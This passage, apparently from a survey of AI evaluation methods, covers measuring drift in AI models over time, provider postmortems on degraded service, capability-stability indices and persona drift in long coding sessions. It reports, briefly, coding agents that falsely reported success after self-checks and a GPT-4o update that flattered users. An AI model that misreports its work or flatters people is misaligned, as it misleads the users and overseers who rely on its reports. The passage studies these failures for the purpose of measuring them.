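If the assistant has accuracy p on n independent items at each checkpoint, the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is √(2p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.7 and n = 500, the standard error is 0.029, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 5.7 percentage points. Chance could therefore easily produce the assistant's fall from 70% to 67%.

To plan a test that would detect such a fall, the tester can use

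n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With p₁ = 0.70 and p₂ = 0.67, the tester needs about 3,750 items at each checkpoint.

Using the same items both times can greatly reduce n, the number of items needed. A hard bug is hard on both days, so differences in difficulty cancel out and only the items whose result changes matter. Suppose 7.5% of items go from pass to fail and 4.5% go from fail to pass. The net fall is still three points, but n is now (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 − 0.03²) / 0.03², or about 1,040. The size of the reduction depends on how few results change. If the results on the two days were unrelated, about 43% of items would change and n would return to 3,750.

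Repeated runs help less than the number of answers suggests. Five runs of 500 items give 2,500 answers, and treating those as 2,500 independent items would give a margin of only 2.5 points. Lin lists this mistake, pseudoreplication, among the common failures in research on language models. At 70% accuracy, the variance of a single graded answer is 0.21. Suppose 0.15 of that comes from differences between items and 0.06 from chance variation between runs of the same item. Averaging five runs reduces only the second part, from 0.06 to 0.012. The 95% margins on a difference, with 500 items at each checkpoint, are then:

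| Items | One run per item | Five runs per item |
|---|---|---|
| New items at each checkpoint | 5.7 points | 5.0 points |
| Same items at both checkpoints | 3.0 points | 1.4 points |

The margins in the bottom row apply to change on those 500 items. To extend the result to other bugs, the tester has to allow for the possibility that performance has changed more on some kinds of bug than on others.

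### The 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions

A large and statistically clear difference can still mislead if the test items are badly chosen. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of their paper, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

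The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the prime test was prime. The March model called nearly every number prime and the June model called nearly every number not prime, so both would have scored about 50% on an even mix of primes and other numbers. In the code test, the June model often added formatting marks around its program, and the grader counted this as a failure without checking the code inside. GPT-4's behaviour had clearly changed, and the new formatting could break software that ran its output directly, but these two tests gave little evidence that it had lost an ability.

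*Version Drift* concludes more narrowly from the same study that outside testers can establish that outputs changed but usually not why, because they can't see the provider's system.

### Changes that providers traced in their own services

Providers can look for the cause of a change, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published several such investigations. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that it expected a subtle change and so did not proactively announce it. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch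 test for sycophancy, so more items in its existing tests would not have helped.

From August to early September 2025, three infrastructure faults lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one that sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first and, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. If misrouted requests had succeeded 50% of the time instead of 70%, the overall success rate would have fallen by 0.16 percentage points at first and by 3.2 in the worst hour. A tester would need about 1.3 million independent items per checkpoint to detect the smaller drop.

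Some users fared much worse than these averages suggest, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during the period had at least one misrouted message. A tester who sends 20 requests in five minutes may also reach only one group of servers, so spreading the runs over different hours and accounts is better. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

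OpenAI investigated its coding agent, Codex, after complaints increased in autumn 2025. The team found no single large cause (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). It did find slightly worse results on some older hardware, and a bug that affected under 0.25% of sessions and could make the model switch languages mid-sentence. Usage had also changed, as people connected more tools and a growing share of sessions used compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. The team's evaluations confirmed that performance got worse with each compaction in a session, so part of the apparent decline may have come from more frequent compaction.

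The investigation missed another fault, which a developer's account, *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traces to a version that OpenAI released on 1 October 2025. The team had run evaluations on that version, but the developer reported the fault on 8 January 2026, ten weeks after the team published its findings.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the harness that made Claude Code seem less capable in spring 2026. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short, which hurt code quality. It had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April.

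None of these changes affected the API, which developers use to send requests to the model from their own software. A tester with a pinned model and a private harness would have measured no decline. Someone who tested Claude Code but opened a new session for every item would still have missed the bug in idle sessions. The instruction to keep replies short had passed several weeks of internal testing, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop.

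A tester can use a saved copy of the assistant's day-1 state to separate the effect of changes in the service from the effect of the assistant's notes. On day 30, the tester runs the day-1 copy and a day-30 copy through the current service. Suppose the day-1 copy originally scored 70% and now scores 66%, while the day-30 copy scores 65%. The service then accounts for about four points of the fall and the month's notes for one. The notes might have had a different effect under the old service, so this split applies to the assistant as it runs now.

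### Regular monitoring from outside

Metaxa and Engler (2026) propose that researchers ask AI services the same questions every day or week and keep the answers. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, they argue that single audits are not enough for services that change often, leave no lasting public record, sit inside larger software and adapt to each user. For example, if nobody asked a chatbot about voting rules last month, researchers cannot find out now what it would have told people.

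Metaxa and Engler's own project, AI Watchman, sends weekly queries on hundreds of topics. Its preliminary results suggest that GPT-4.1 refused substantially more requests about Israel in August 2025. A month later, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion, returning to its earlier rate within a week. Metaxa and Engler say these observations cannot prove a cause but may reflect company policy.

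Brief jumps like these are hard to interpret when a monitor covers so many topics. With 300 topics and a 5% false-alarm rate, about 15 would appear to change each week even if nothing had changed. Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times, which is enough to detect only large changes in the answers to one prompt. With 20 repeats and a refusal rate of about 20%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two weeks is roughly 25 points. A monitor can detect smaller changes by combining several prompts on each topic, and can reduce false alarms by repeating any surprising result the next day before publishing it.

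All this is expensive, especially across many models and languages. Metaxa and Engler ask AI companies for cheaper research access and ask foundations and universities to build shared infrastructure. They also want US government funding through the National Science Foundation and legal protection for researchers whom companies might sue. *Version Drift* suggests combining scheduled tests with extra ones after known changes, such as a new model snapshot or a revised system prompt. The extra tests cost less than constant monitoring, but someone has to know about the change, and Anthropic took weeks to identify the faults in its own service in 2025.

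Weekly queries from fresh accounts would also miss problems that appear only after a system has built up a history with its user. To find those, a monitor would need long-lived accounts with scripted histories, each paired with a fresh account to show whether the service itself had changed.

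## Measuring whether a capability profile persists

A general-purpose system's abilities can change separately. Over a month, the developer's coding assistant might get better at recalling project conventions and worse at planning, while its arithmetic stays the same. A system's capability profile is the set of scores for all its abilities at one time. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) proposes indices for measuring whether such a profile persists, extending an existing battery of tests in ten cognitive domains.

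### The ten-domain battery

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its test battery is based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which arranges human mental abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the battery builds its ten domains from a standard list of sixteen broad abilities, leaving out six physical or sensory ones.

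Each domain contributes up to 10 points to an AGI score out of 100. The last column gives alternative weights from Reynolds's paper.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Reynolds's example weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 13% |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 12% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 13% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 14% |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 12% |
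| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 7% |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 8% |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 8% |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 6% |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 100% |

The storage tests already involve two occasions. A tester might introduce the system to several fictional people and then, in a new session and after "48 hours' worth of experiences", ask about their hobbies. External tools must be turned off. Both models scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of capability contortions, workarounds that developers often use to hide such gaps. For example, a very long context window can stand in for long-term storage. They recommend publishing the whole profile, because a system could score 90 in total and still have a kind of amnesia. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition doesn't state whether performing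 well when prompted is enough.

### Abilities and what holds them together

Reynolds regards the battery as a major improvement on narrow benchmarks but objects that it treats intelligence as a checklist. Reynolds instead draws on the philosophy of biology, which describes a species as a homeostatic property cluster. Its members share many traits, and mechanisms such as reproduction and common ancestry keep those traits together, even though individuals vary and the boundaries are fuzzy. On Reynolds's account, intelligence is also a cluster, made up of abilities and the mechanisms that keep them together under stress. For example, a person whose working memory suffers under pressure can compensate by focusing on fewer things or relying on long-term knowledge. A test of intelligence should therefore disturb the system and measure how much of its profile survives.

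Reynolds also argues that some abilities matter more to the cluster than others, and proposes the weights

wᵢ = λgᵢ + (1 − λ)sᵢ,

where gᵢ is how strongly domain i goes with general intelligence in people, sᵢ is a judgement of how much other abilities depend on it, and λ is between 0.6 and 0.9. Both g and s add up to 1 across the domains. The main argument for unequal weights is that a system with no long-term storage can't build on experience. Yet the example weights give storage only 7%, less than the 10% it had before. Applied to the table, they raise GPT-5's score from 57 to about 64, although it still stores nothing.

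Weights from human data may not suit AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights partly because reasoning tests predict people's other abilities but may not predict an AI's. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that a single general factor explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that the right weights could change within a year or two.

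### The shape of a profile and its level

The Profile Stability Index (pCSI) measures whether a system's strengths and weaknesses keep the same pattern. The tester runs the ten-domain battery once to get a baseline, then repeats it under several perturbations. Reynolds suggests three kinds:

- delays of 24 hours, 72 hours and 7 days, with a fresh session each time;
- weaker supports, such as a context window cut to a tenth of its maximum length;
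- altered tasks, such as reworded questions or noisy inputs.

The tester announces the kinds of perturbation in advance but draws specific ones at random and publishes the random seeds only afterwards, so developers can't train a system for the exact test.

For each perturbation j, the tester calculates rⱼ, the correlation between the ten baseline scores and the ten new ones. This is the retest correlation from earlier with domains in place of systems. Correlations don't average well directly, so the tester converts each one with Fisher's transformation, zⱼ = arctanh(rⱼ), takes the mean z̄, and converts back:

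r̄ = tanh(z̄), pCSI = (1 + r̄)/2.

The index runs from 0, for a profile turned upside down, to 1, for one with exactly the same shape.

Like any correlation, it ignores the overall level of performance. Suppose a perturbation halves every score. If the baseline scores are aᵢ with average ā, every distance from the average also halves, and

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(aᵢ/2 − ā/2) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(aᵢ/2 − ā/2)²) = ½Σ(aᵢ − ā)² / ½Σ(aᵢ − ā)² = 1.

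So pCSI is 1, although the system has lost half its measured performance. Reynolds recognises this and requires testers to report a level-shift score as well:

Δ = (1/|P|) × Σ min(1, mean score under perturbation j / mean baseline score),

where |P| is the number of perturbations. For the halved profile, Δ is 0.5. The limit of 1 stops an improvement under one perturbation from offsetting a fall under another.

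Both numbers can stay high despite a serious loss in one domain. Reynolds gives an example profile with scores from 45 for storage to 90 for speed and an average of 69.5. If storage falls from 45 to 0 and nothing else changes, the correlation is still 0.89, pCSI is 0.95 and Δ is 0.94. Storage was already the weakest domain, so losing it exaggerates the profile's shape rather than disrupting it. A tester should therefore publish the change in each domain.

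Domain averages can also hide changes in individual items. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) examines data from an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 model-benchmark pairs, the median change in the average score was under 0.7 percentage points, but individual items moved by a median of 6.8 points, because gains on some items cancelled out losses on others. Reporting the average size of the item changes, regardless of direction, reveals these shifts.

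The opposite error is also possible. If a system scores almost the same in every domain, chance alone could bring its pCSI close to 0.5.

### How precise pCSI is, and what 0.5 means

Reynolds gives the standard error of z̄ as 1/√((n − 3)|P|), where n is the number of domains. Take ten domains, five perturbations and an average correlation of 0.7, which makes pCSI 0.85. The 95% interval follows in three steps:

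1. Fisher's transformation gives z̄ = arctanh(0.7) = 0.867, with a standard error of 1/√35 = 0.169.
2. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from 0.536 to 1.199.
3. Converting back gives correlations from 0.490 to 0.833, and so a pCSI from about 0.745 to 0.917.

Reynolds suggests calling a profile robust when pCSI is at least 0.85. A system exactly on that line could be well below it.

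The real uncertainty is probably greater. The formula treats the five correlations as independent, but they all use the same baseline, so a chance error in the baseline affects all of them. If they were completely dependent, five perturbations would carry no more information than one, and the interval would run from 0.56 to 0.96. Reynolds recommends checking the result with a bootstrap, which recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the perturbations. This can't detect an error in the baseline, because every resample uses the same one, but running the baseline battery several times would reveal it.

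Reynolds also misinterprets the middle of the scale. A pCSI of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of zero, which means that the new profile has no linear relation to the old one, yet Reynolds describes a score near 0.5 as halfway to random reorganisation. The halfway point is a correlation of 0.5, which gives a pCSI of 0.75. Similarly, Reynolds calls a system highly brittle below 0.3, but a score that low requires an average correlation below −0.4. The system's strong domains would have to become its weak ones, and random scrambling would rarely produce that across five perturbations.

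### What a delay can and cannot change

Reynolds introduces the problem with the example of a model that scores 70% on reasoning problems, then 30% on similar problems in a new session 24 hours later. If the model is frozen and the first test also began in a fresh session, the delay can't have caused the drop, because the expected score is the same however much time passes. Possible causes include helpful material in the context window during the first test, harder problems in the second, or a change in the service.

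A tester can separate these explanations by testing in the original session, in a fresh session a few minutes later, and in another fresh session the next day. A drop between the original session and the first fresh one points to lost context. A drop between the two fresh sessions points to the service or to an overnight change in the stored state.

For a system with a memory store, the work it does during the delay usually matters more than the delay itself. New notes can crowd out old ones, whereas an idle store stays the same unless software edits or expires its contents. Hendrycks and colleagues' battery requires 48 hours' worth of experiences, which is therefore better than a 48-hour wait. A tester could leave one copy of the coding assistant idle for a week, give another copy a week of work, and then compare the two.

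This is a problem for Reynolds's prediction that after 72 hours, models with poor durable learning will lose more of their reasoning ability than models with good durable learning. Reynolds would count equal losses as evidence against the theory. But a frozen model has no durable learning, and its reasoning doesn't decline during the delay, so it would contradict the prediction almost automatically. A fairer test would use problems that depend on something the system learned in an earlier session.

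Uninformative delays can also inflate pCSI. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale near 1, so near-perfect correlations have a large effect on the average. Suppose a frozen model gets a correlation of 0.99 after each of three delays, but only 0.2 under each of two perturbations that weaken its supports. The ordinary average is 0.67, but Fisher's method gives an average of 0.93 and a pCSI of 0.97. If any correlation is exactly 1, its transformed value is infinite and pCSI becomes 1 regardless of the other correlations. The tester should calculate a separate result for each kind of perturbation and cap correlations just below 1.

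### Durable learning

A stable profile doesn't show that a system can learn. The Durable Learning Index (dCSI) measures whether it keeps what someone has taught it. The tester teaches the system a set of facts, procedures and concepts, tests each item immediately, and tests it again in fresh sessions after 24, 72 and 168 hours. The index is

dCSI = average over items and delays of min(1, later score / score just after teaching).

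If the coding assistant scores 0.9 on an item just after teaching and then 0.9, 0.72 and 0.45 on three later tests, the ratios to the first score are 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and the item contributes their mean, 0.77. As a rough comparison, Reynolds suggests that people might retain 85% after a day and 70% after a week.

Reynolds excludes any item with a baseline accuracy below 0.1 or above 0.95 but doesn't say whether the baseline is measured before or after teaching. If it is measured before, the rule excludes facts the system didn't know at all, such as the name of the developer's new server, and these are the best items for a test of learning. If it is measured after, the rule excludes everything the system learned perfectly. The stated reasons suggest that the two limits should apply to different scores. The lower limit is meant to prevent division by a tiny number, so it should apply to the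 score after teaching, which is the denominator. The upper limit is meant to remove things the system already knew, so it should apply to the score before teaching.

Testing before teaching would also fix a problem in the formula. Suppose the assistant gets 60% on a kind of question before a lesson, 80% just after it and 60% a week later. It has kept nothing from the lesson, but the ratio is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. A better measure is the share of the gain that remains:

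(later score − score before teaching) / (score after teaching − score before teaching).

In this case it is zero.

The result also depends on what the tester allows in the later sessions. Reynolds's protocol rules out tools, carried-over context and other supports. If the memory store counts as a support, the coding assistant will fail on every new fact about the project, because its weights have not changed. If the tester allows the store, the same test measures whether the harness saves the right notes, loads them at the right time and gets the model to use them.

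### Improvement after feedback

The Error-Decay Index (eCSI) measures whether a system corrects itself. The system gets several attempts at a task, typically five, with brief feedback after each attempt except the last. The tester records the error rates e₁ to e₅ and calculates

I = max(0, (e₁ − e₅)/e₁),

B = sum of all increases in error / sum of all changes in error, ignoring sign,

eCSI = I × (1 − B).

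I is the overall improvement and B is the share of movement in the wrong direction. If the error rates are 0.8, 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, then I is 0.75. The increases total 0.1 and all the changes total 0.8, so B is 0.125 and eCSI is 0.66.

Reynolds illustrates the penalty for backsliding with a system that has I = 0.8 and B = 0.6, which gives an eCSI of 0.32. No system can have both values, because when B is above 0.5, the increases in error outweigh the decreases and the system finishes with more errors than it started with. I is then zero, and so is eCSI.

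A more practical problem comes from counting only tasks on which the system does badly at first, with an error rate of at least 0.2. Suppose each attempt at a pass-or-fail task has a 50% chance of success and the system ignores all feedback. Half the tasks it fails at first will still end in success by luck, and its average eCSI will be about 0.42. To measure the effect of feedback, the tester needs a comparison group of attempts at the same tasks without feedback.

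All five attempts can also take place in one session, so an assistant with a high eCSI could still repeat the same mistake the next day.

### Combining the indices

Reynolds combines the three indices with a geometric mean:

CSI = (pCSI × dCSI × eCSI)^(1/3).

A system with pCSI and eCSI of 0.9 but dCSI of 0.2 has a geometric mean of about 0.55 (the cube root of 0.162), compared with an ordinary average of 0.67. The geometric mean suits the cluster theory, which holds that strength in one mechanism can't fully make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which also builds on CHC theory, calculates an AGI score for a range of exponents rather than choosing one. The exponents determine how far strengths can offset weaknesses, and the paper reports the area under the resulting curve.

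CSI does not include the level shift, so a system can lose half its performance under every perturbation without lowering the pCSI component. But a complete failure of durable learning brings CSI close to zero. Reynolds replaces zeros with one millionth, so a system with zero on dCSI and 0.9 on the other two indices gets a CSI of about 0.01.

That matters for the paper's proposals on regulation. Reynolds sketches tiers of oversight that apply only to systems that are both broadly capable and stable. Enhanced monitoring, for example, would apply to systems with a weighted AGI score above 60% and a CSI above 0.75. A very capable model without lasting memory would fall outside every tier, and a developer could avoid a safety review by switching memory off for the test. Such a model could still be dangerous within a single session, so high capability alone should be enough to warrant scrutiny.

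Reynolds presents the thresholds and examples as illustrations that need real data. Some examples contain arithmetic errors. One lists components of 0.85, 0.71 and 0.68 with a CSI of 0.72, but the formula gives 0.74. No later study appears to have calculated the indices for a real system. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reuses the battery's published scores, and Reynolds's 2026 paper examines how far benchmark results carry over to other settings but does not use the indices.

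The most useful test would be of Reynolds's prediction about deployment. If two systems have total scores within five points of each other but CSIs that differ by at least 0.2, the more stable system should have better-calibrated confidence and succeed more often at long tasks within six months. If it doesn't, the combined index adds little to a snapshot score.

### Supports that extend an ability and supports that replace one

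Many systems perform well only with supports such as a long context window, a search tool or a database. Reynolds calls a support compensatory if it extends an ability the system already has, and contorted if it replaces one the system lacks. To tell the two apart, a tester measures performance with full supports, then with damaged ones, then with none. To damage the supports, the tester might corrupt 30% of a database or limit the context window to a fifth of its length.

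In one hypothetical example, a system retrieves facts with 80% accuracy when it has a long context window, 45% when the window is limited, and 20% without the earlier context. A second system uses a database, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 70% when entries are corrupted and to 65% when the database is removed. Reynolds classes the long context window as contorted and the database as compensatory.

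| Evidence | Compensatory support | Contorted support |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in performance | Under 20 points at each step | Over 30 points when damaged, or near-total collapse when removed |
| Profile stability | pCSI above 0.7 | pCSI below 0.5 |
| Durable learning | Within 20% of its baseline when supports are damaged | dCSI near zero |

These limits don't cover falls of 20 to 30 points. They also conflict with Reynolds's prediction elsewhere in the paper that removing a compensatory database will lower retrieval scores by less than 10 points, because removing the database in the example lowers them by 15.

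The strongest objection to the whole approach is that removing a memory store tests a different system. The coding assistant is a model, a harness and a store working together, so its score without the store describes a combination that the developer may never use. Reynolds's own later paper supports this objection. It treats a base model and a model connected to a database as different objects, and requires separate evidence before applying a result for one to the other.

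A large fall also doesn't show that the support is a poor substitute for real memory. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting a model's weights. If a tester detached that module, the system would forget everything it had learned since release, just as the coding assistant does without its notes. The module would therefore look like a contortion under the removal test too.

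The removal test is useful whether or not the store counts as part of what has the capability, as long as the tester labels each result with the configuration it describes. The score with the store indicates what the developer can expect on a normal day, and the score without it indicates what happens if the store fails to load. Reynolds also wants systems scored both with full supports and with damaged or minimal ones, but would base the weighted AGI score on the performance that survives without full supports. A report that gave only that score would omit the result with full supports, which most users need.

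Unlike the other two conditions, the damaged condition can also measure whether an assistant checks its notes. Suppose the tester changes 30 of the assistant's 100 project notes so that they contradict the code, and asks one question about each note. An assistant that trusts every note will get 70 answers right. One that checks its notes against the code could get nearly all of them right, even though both assistants would score 100 with an accurate store.

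## Testing stability within a long session

The context window changes more than anything else during a coding session. By turn 200 it may hold the developer's instructions, dozens of files, several failed repairs and a summary of everything before turn 120. A long-session test measures whether the assistant still plans, remembers and follows instructions as well as it did at the start. If its performance has dropped, the test should also show which part of the context is responsible.

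### From a fresh baseline to a copied session

A basic test has five steps:

1. The tester gives a set of probes, which are short questions or tasks with fixed scoring rules, to several fresh sessions.
2. The assistant works through a long series of ordinary jobs in one session, without seeing any probes.
3. The harness saves a copy of the session at points chosen in advance, such as turns 10, 50, 100 and 200, and just before and after each compaction.
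4. The tester puts one probe to each copy and then discards it.
5. The tester compares the scores at each point with those of fresh sessions run on the same day.

The intermediate measurements matter because different patterns can end at the same score. Suppose fresh sessions follow a testing instruction 95% of the time. One assistant scores 80% at all four measurements, while another scores 94%, 90%, 85% and 80%. Both finish 15 percentage points below the fresh-session rate, but shorter sessions would help only the second, because the first dropped almost as soon as it had any work in its context.

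*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) used an early version of this method, pairing each standing instruction with a probe question and a small program that scored the reply from 0 to 1. For a chatbot told to always reply in French, the probe might ask what to do in London as a tourist, and the program would measure how much of the answer was in French. A chatbot told to be joyful was asked to describe its most disappointing experience. These programs apply the same standard at turn 5 and turn 500, which human graders may not, but they work only for instructions whose effects are easy to detect in the text.

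*CTXAgent* (2026) applies the idea to coding agents and controls how far back in the session the needed information appears. Its longest session has 212 turns and about 1.5 million tokens (words or word fragments). It mixes the coding exercises with facts to recall later and rules that apply to every reply. It also has the agent print a random number from a file, then deletes the file so that the agent has to recall the number from the conversation instead of reopening the file.

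### Separating length from what the session contains

A long session has more text, more turns, more mistakes and usually more compactions than a short one. Any of these could lower the score at turn 200, so evaluators need a separate comparison to test each one.

| Possible cause | Comparison | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Token count | The real session against meaningless filler | Length and division into turns |
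| Number of turns | Information in one message against the same information over many | The information |
| Earlier errors | The session as it happened against a copy with the errors repaired | The task and approximate length |
| Topic | Coding against, say, personal advice | Length, turns and probes |
| Compaction | The full history against a summary of it | The work done and the next request |

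*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared how models perform when given complete instructions and when a simulated user supplies the same instructions in pieces over several turns. It ran each instruction repeatedly to separate aptitude (how well a model does in its best runs) from unreliability (the gap between its best and worst runs). Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average. The best and worst runs of the same task then differed by about 50 percentage points, and models with higher aptitude were about as unreliable as the others.

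An average alone would not show this difference. Suppose a model's best and worst runs score 90 and 70 with complete instructions, but 76 and 26 with split ones. The midpoint falls by 29 points, although the best run falls by only 14. The model can still do most of the work, and the user's main problem is that the same conversation may go well one day and badly the next.

The paper traced the loss to four behaviors. Models proposed full answers too early, relied on their own wrong attempts, gave too much weight to the first and last turns, and wrote long replies that introduced new assumptions. Three of these depend on what the model has already written, so they would not appear if a tester only padded the context with filler. The figures come from 2025 models and from conversations that start with missing information. A developer who gives a complete specification in the first turn avoids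 part of the problem, however long the session becomes.

Earlier errors are harder to isolate when each task builds on the last. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tested agents on 32 everyday projects in a simulated world of 70 web applications. The strongest model, using an agent harness, completed 38.5% of the subtasks, and no configuration finished a whole project. On a sample of subtasks with identical scoring, agents did substantially worse within complete projects than in isolation. But later subtasks used values and files from earlier ones, so an agent could fail at step 20 because of a wrong figure from step 3, even if its reasoning had not declined.

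A tester can separate the effect of a long history from the effect of faulty files by varying the session and the files independently. Suppose the coding assistant passes 80% of steps in a fresh session with correct files, 60% in a fresh session with the files it produced itself, and 75% in the long session with correct files. The faulty files lower the pass rate by 20 points, and the long history lowers it by five. The tester should also run the long session with the assistant's own files, because the two problems together may lower the pass rate by more than 25 points. When replacing files in a long session, the tester needs to tell the assistant that a colleague has repaired them, or it may rely on the old versions in its history.

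An agent can fail most long tasks even if its performance doesn't decline as it works. If it has a constant 90% chance of passing each step, and the steps are independent, it will complete only about 35% of ten-step tasks (0.9¹⁰). *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gave agents 69 software tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps that built on the agent's own code, and found that they often passed individual steps but rarely completed whole tasks. A constant failure rate per step could produce much of that pattern. The paper's more informative finding is that failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations, which is a failure of self-monitoring.

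### Changes of character in real coding sessions

*ContextEcho* used copied sessions and filler to study how coding agents talk about themselves. Twenty-nine people donated 57 long sessions, 32 from Claude Code and 25 from OpenAI's Codex. The sessions range from 28 to 2,484 user turns and contain 169 compactions in total. Most of the sessions involve software engineering, and a few involve research or writing.

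The main comparison took one Claude Code session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, copied it at 12 points, and gave the copies to 23 models. The full set of 25 probes covers identity, experiences, preferences, relationships and coding. The headline results use the five coding probes, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 means fully like the usual assistant. An answer that disclaimed any preference scored 3, and one that chose Python scored 0. The drift gap is

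Δ = average score after filler − average score after the real session,

so a positive gap means that the real session moved the model away from its usual manner. The filler has the same number of characters and the same turn structure as the real text.

| Model | After filler | After real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
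| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Seventeen of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Neither the developer nor the use of extended reasoning predicted the size of the gap. On simple factual questions, such as the capital of France, 21 of the 22 models tested showed no gap, so the models had not become generally confused. The paper treats Opus 4.1 as a puzzling exception among Anthropic's models, but its score after filler was already the lowest of all 23, so it had less room to fall. That explanation doesn't apply to Llama 3.3 70B, which scored high in both conditions.

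The gap appeared early. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one agent step, while Sonnet 4.6 had almost none after five steps and 0.68 after 25. Across all 57 sessions, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model, the gap was already present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. Shuffled text from the same session and text from unrelated sessions shifted the answers about as much as the real history did. This looks like a reaction to being in the middle of coding work rather than gradual drift. Comparing only the start and end of a session would not have distinguished the two.

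The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. The average gap across the 57 sessions was 0.165 with the main judge model, but five judges from different model families gave averages from −0.116 to 0.166. The consensus of all five was 0.037, about 1% of the scale. Rankings of the models were more stable, and the open-weight model Qwen3-32B had a positive gap in every session, averaging 0.47. Newer models showed no consistent pattern. In a later extension to models available in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, Fable 5.1 had 0.16 and GPT-6 had 0.01.

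Compaction changed the gap by an average of −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.019. This interval rules out a full reset, which would have changed the gap by about −0.165, but compaction might still remove up to nearly half of it.

The practical effects were mixed. When the tester asked for only one shell command, four Anthropic models wrote longer replies after real sessions than after filler, with median length ratios between 1.5 and 10. In a separate test of the next tool call, three models chose more accurate arguments after the real session than after an unrelated one. This advantage nearly vanished when the next job differed from the recent work, so it probably came from having the relevant file names and error messages in context. A change in how an agent talks about itself is therefore poor evidence that its coding has become worse.

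*ContextEcho* also tested a recovery method, a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens that reminds the model it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences and demonstrates a terse answer. On ten sessions, the exchange raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 1.54 to 2.91, and the effect lasted for at least 100 further messages. An exchange with the same structure about unit conversions raised the score to 2.00, so about a third of the improvement came from the interruption and the terse format. Stating the instruction twice, once before the session text and once just before the probe, worked equally well, with a score of 2.99.

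These recovery scores are less impressive than they look because the reminder supplies the answers to several probes. A model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences will naturally say so when asked what code it finds beautiful. A stricter test would use probes about traits the reminder does not mention.

Drift also depends on the topic of conversation, though the evidence appears to conflict. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured drift in three open-weight models, using a direction in their internal activations associated with the usual assistant character. The models moved away from that character most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and generally stayed stable in coding. *ContextEcho* found a clear change after coding in Qwen3-32B, one of the same models. But it asked personal questions after the coding had stopped, while *The Assistant Axis* measured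 the model during its coding replies. The two measures can also disagree, since the judge's score did not recover when *ContextEcho* pushed Qwen3-32B's activations back towards the assistant character. A report should therefore state the topics of both the session and the probes.

### Rules that disappear in a summary

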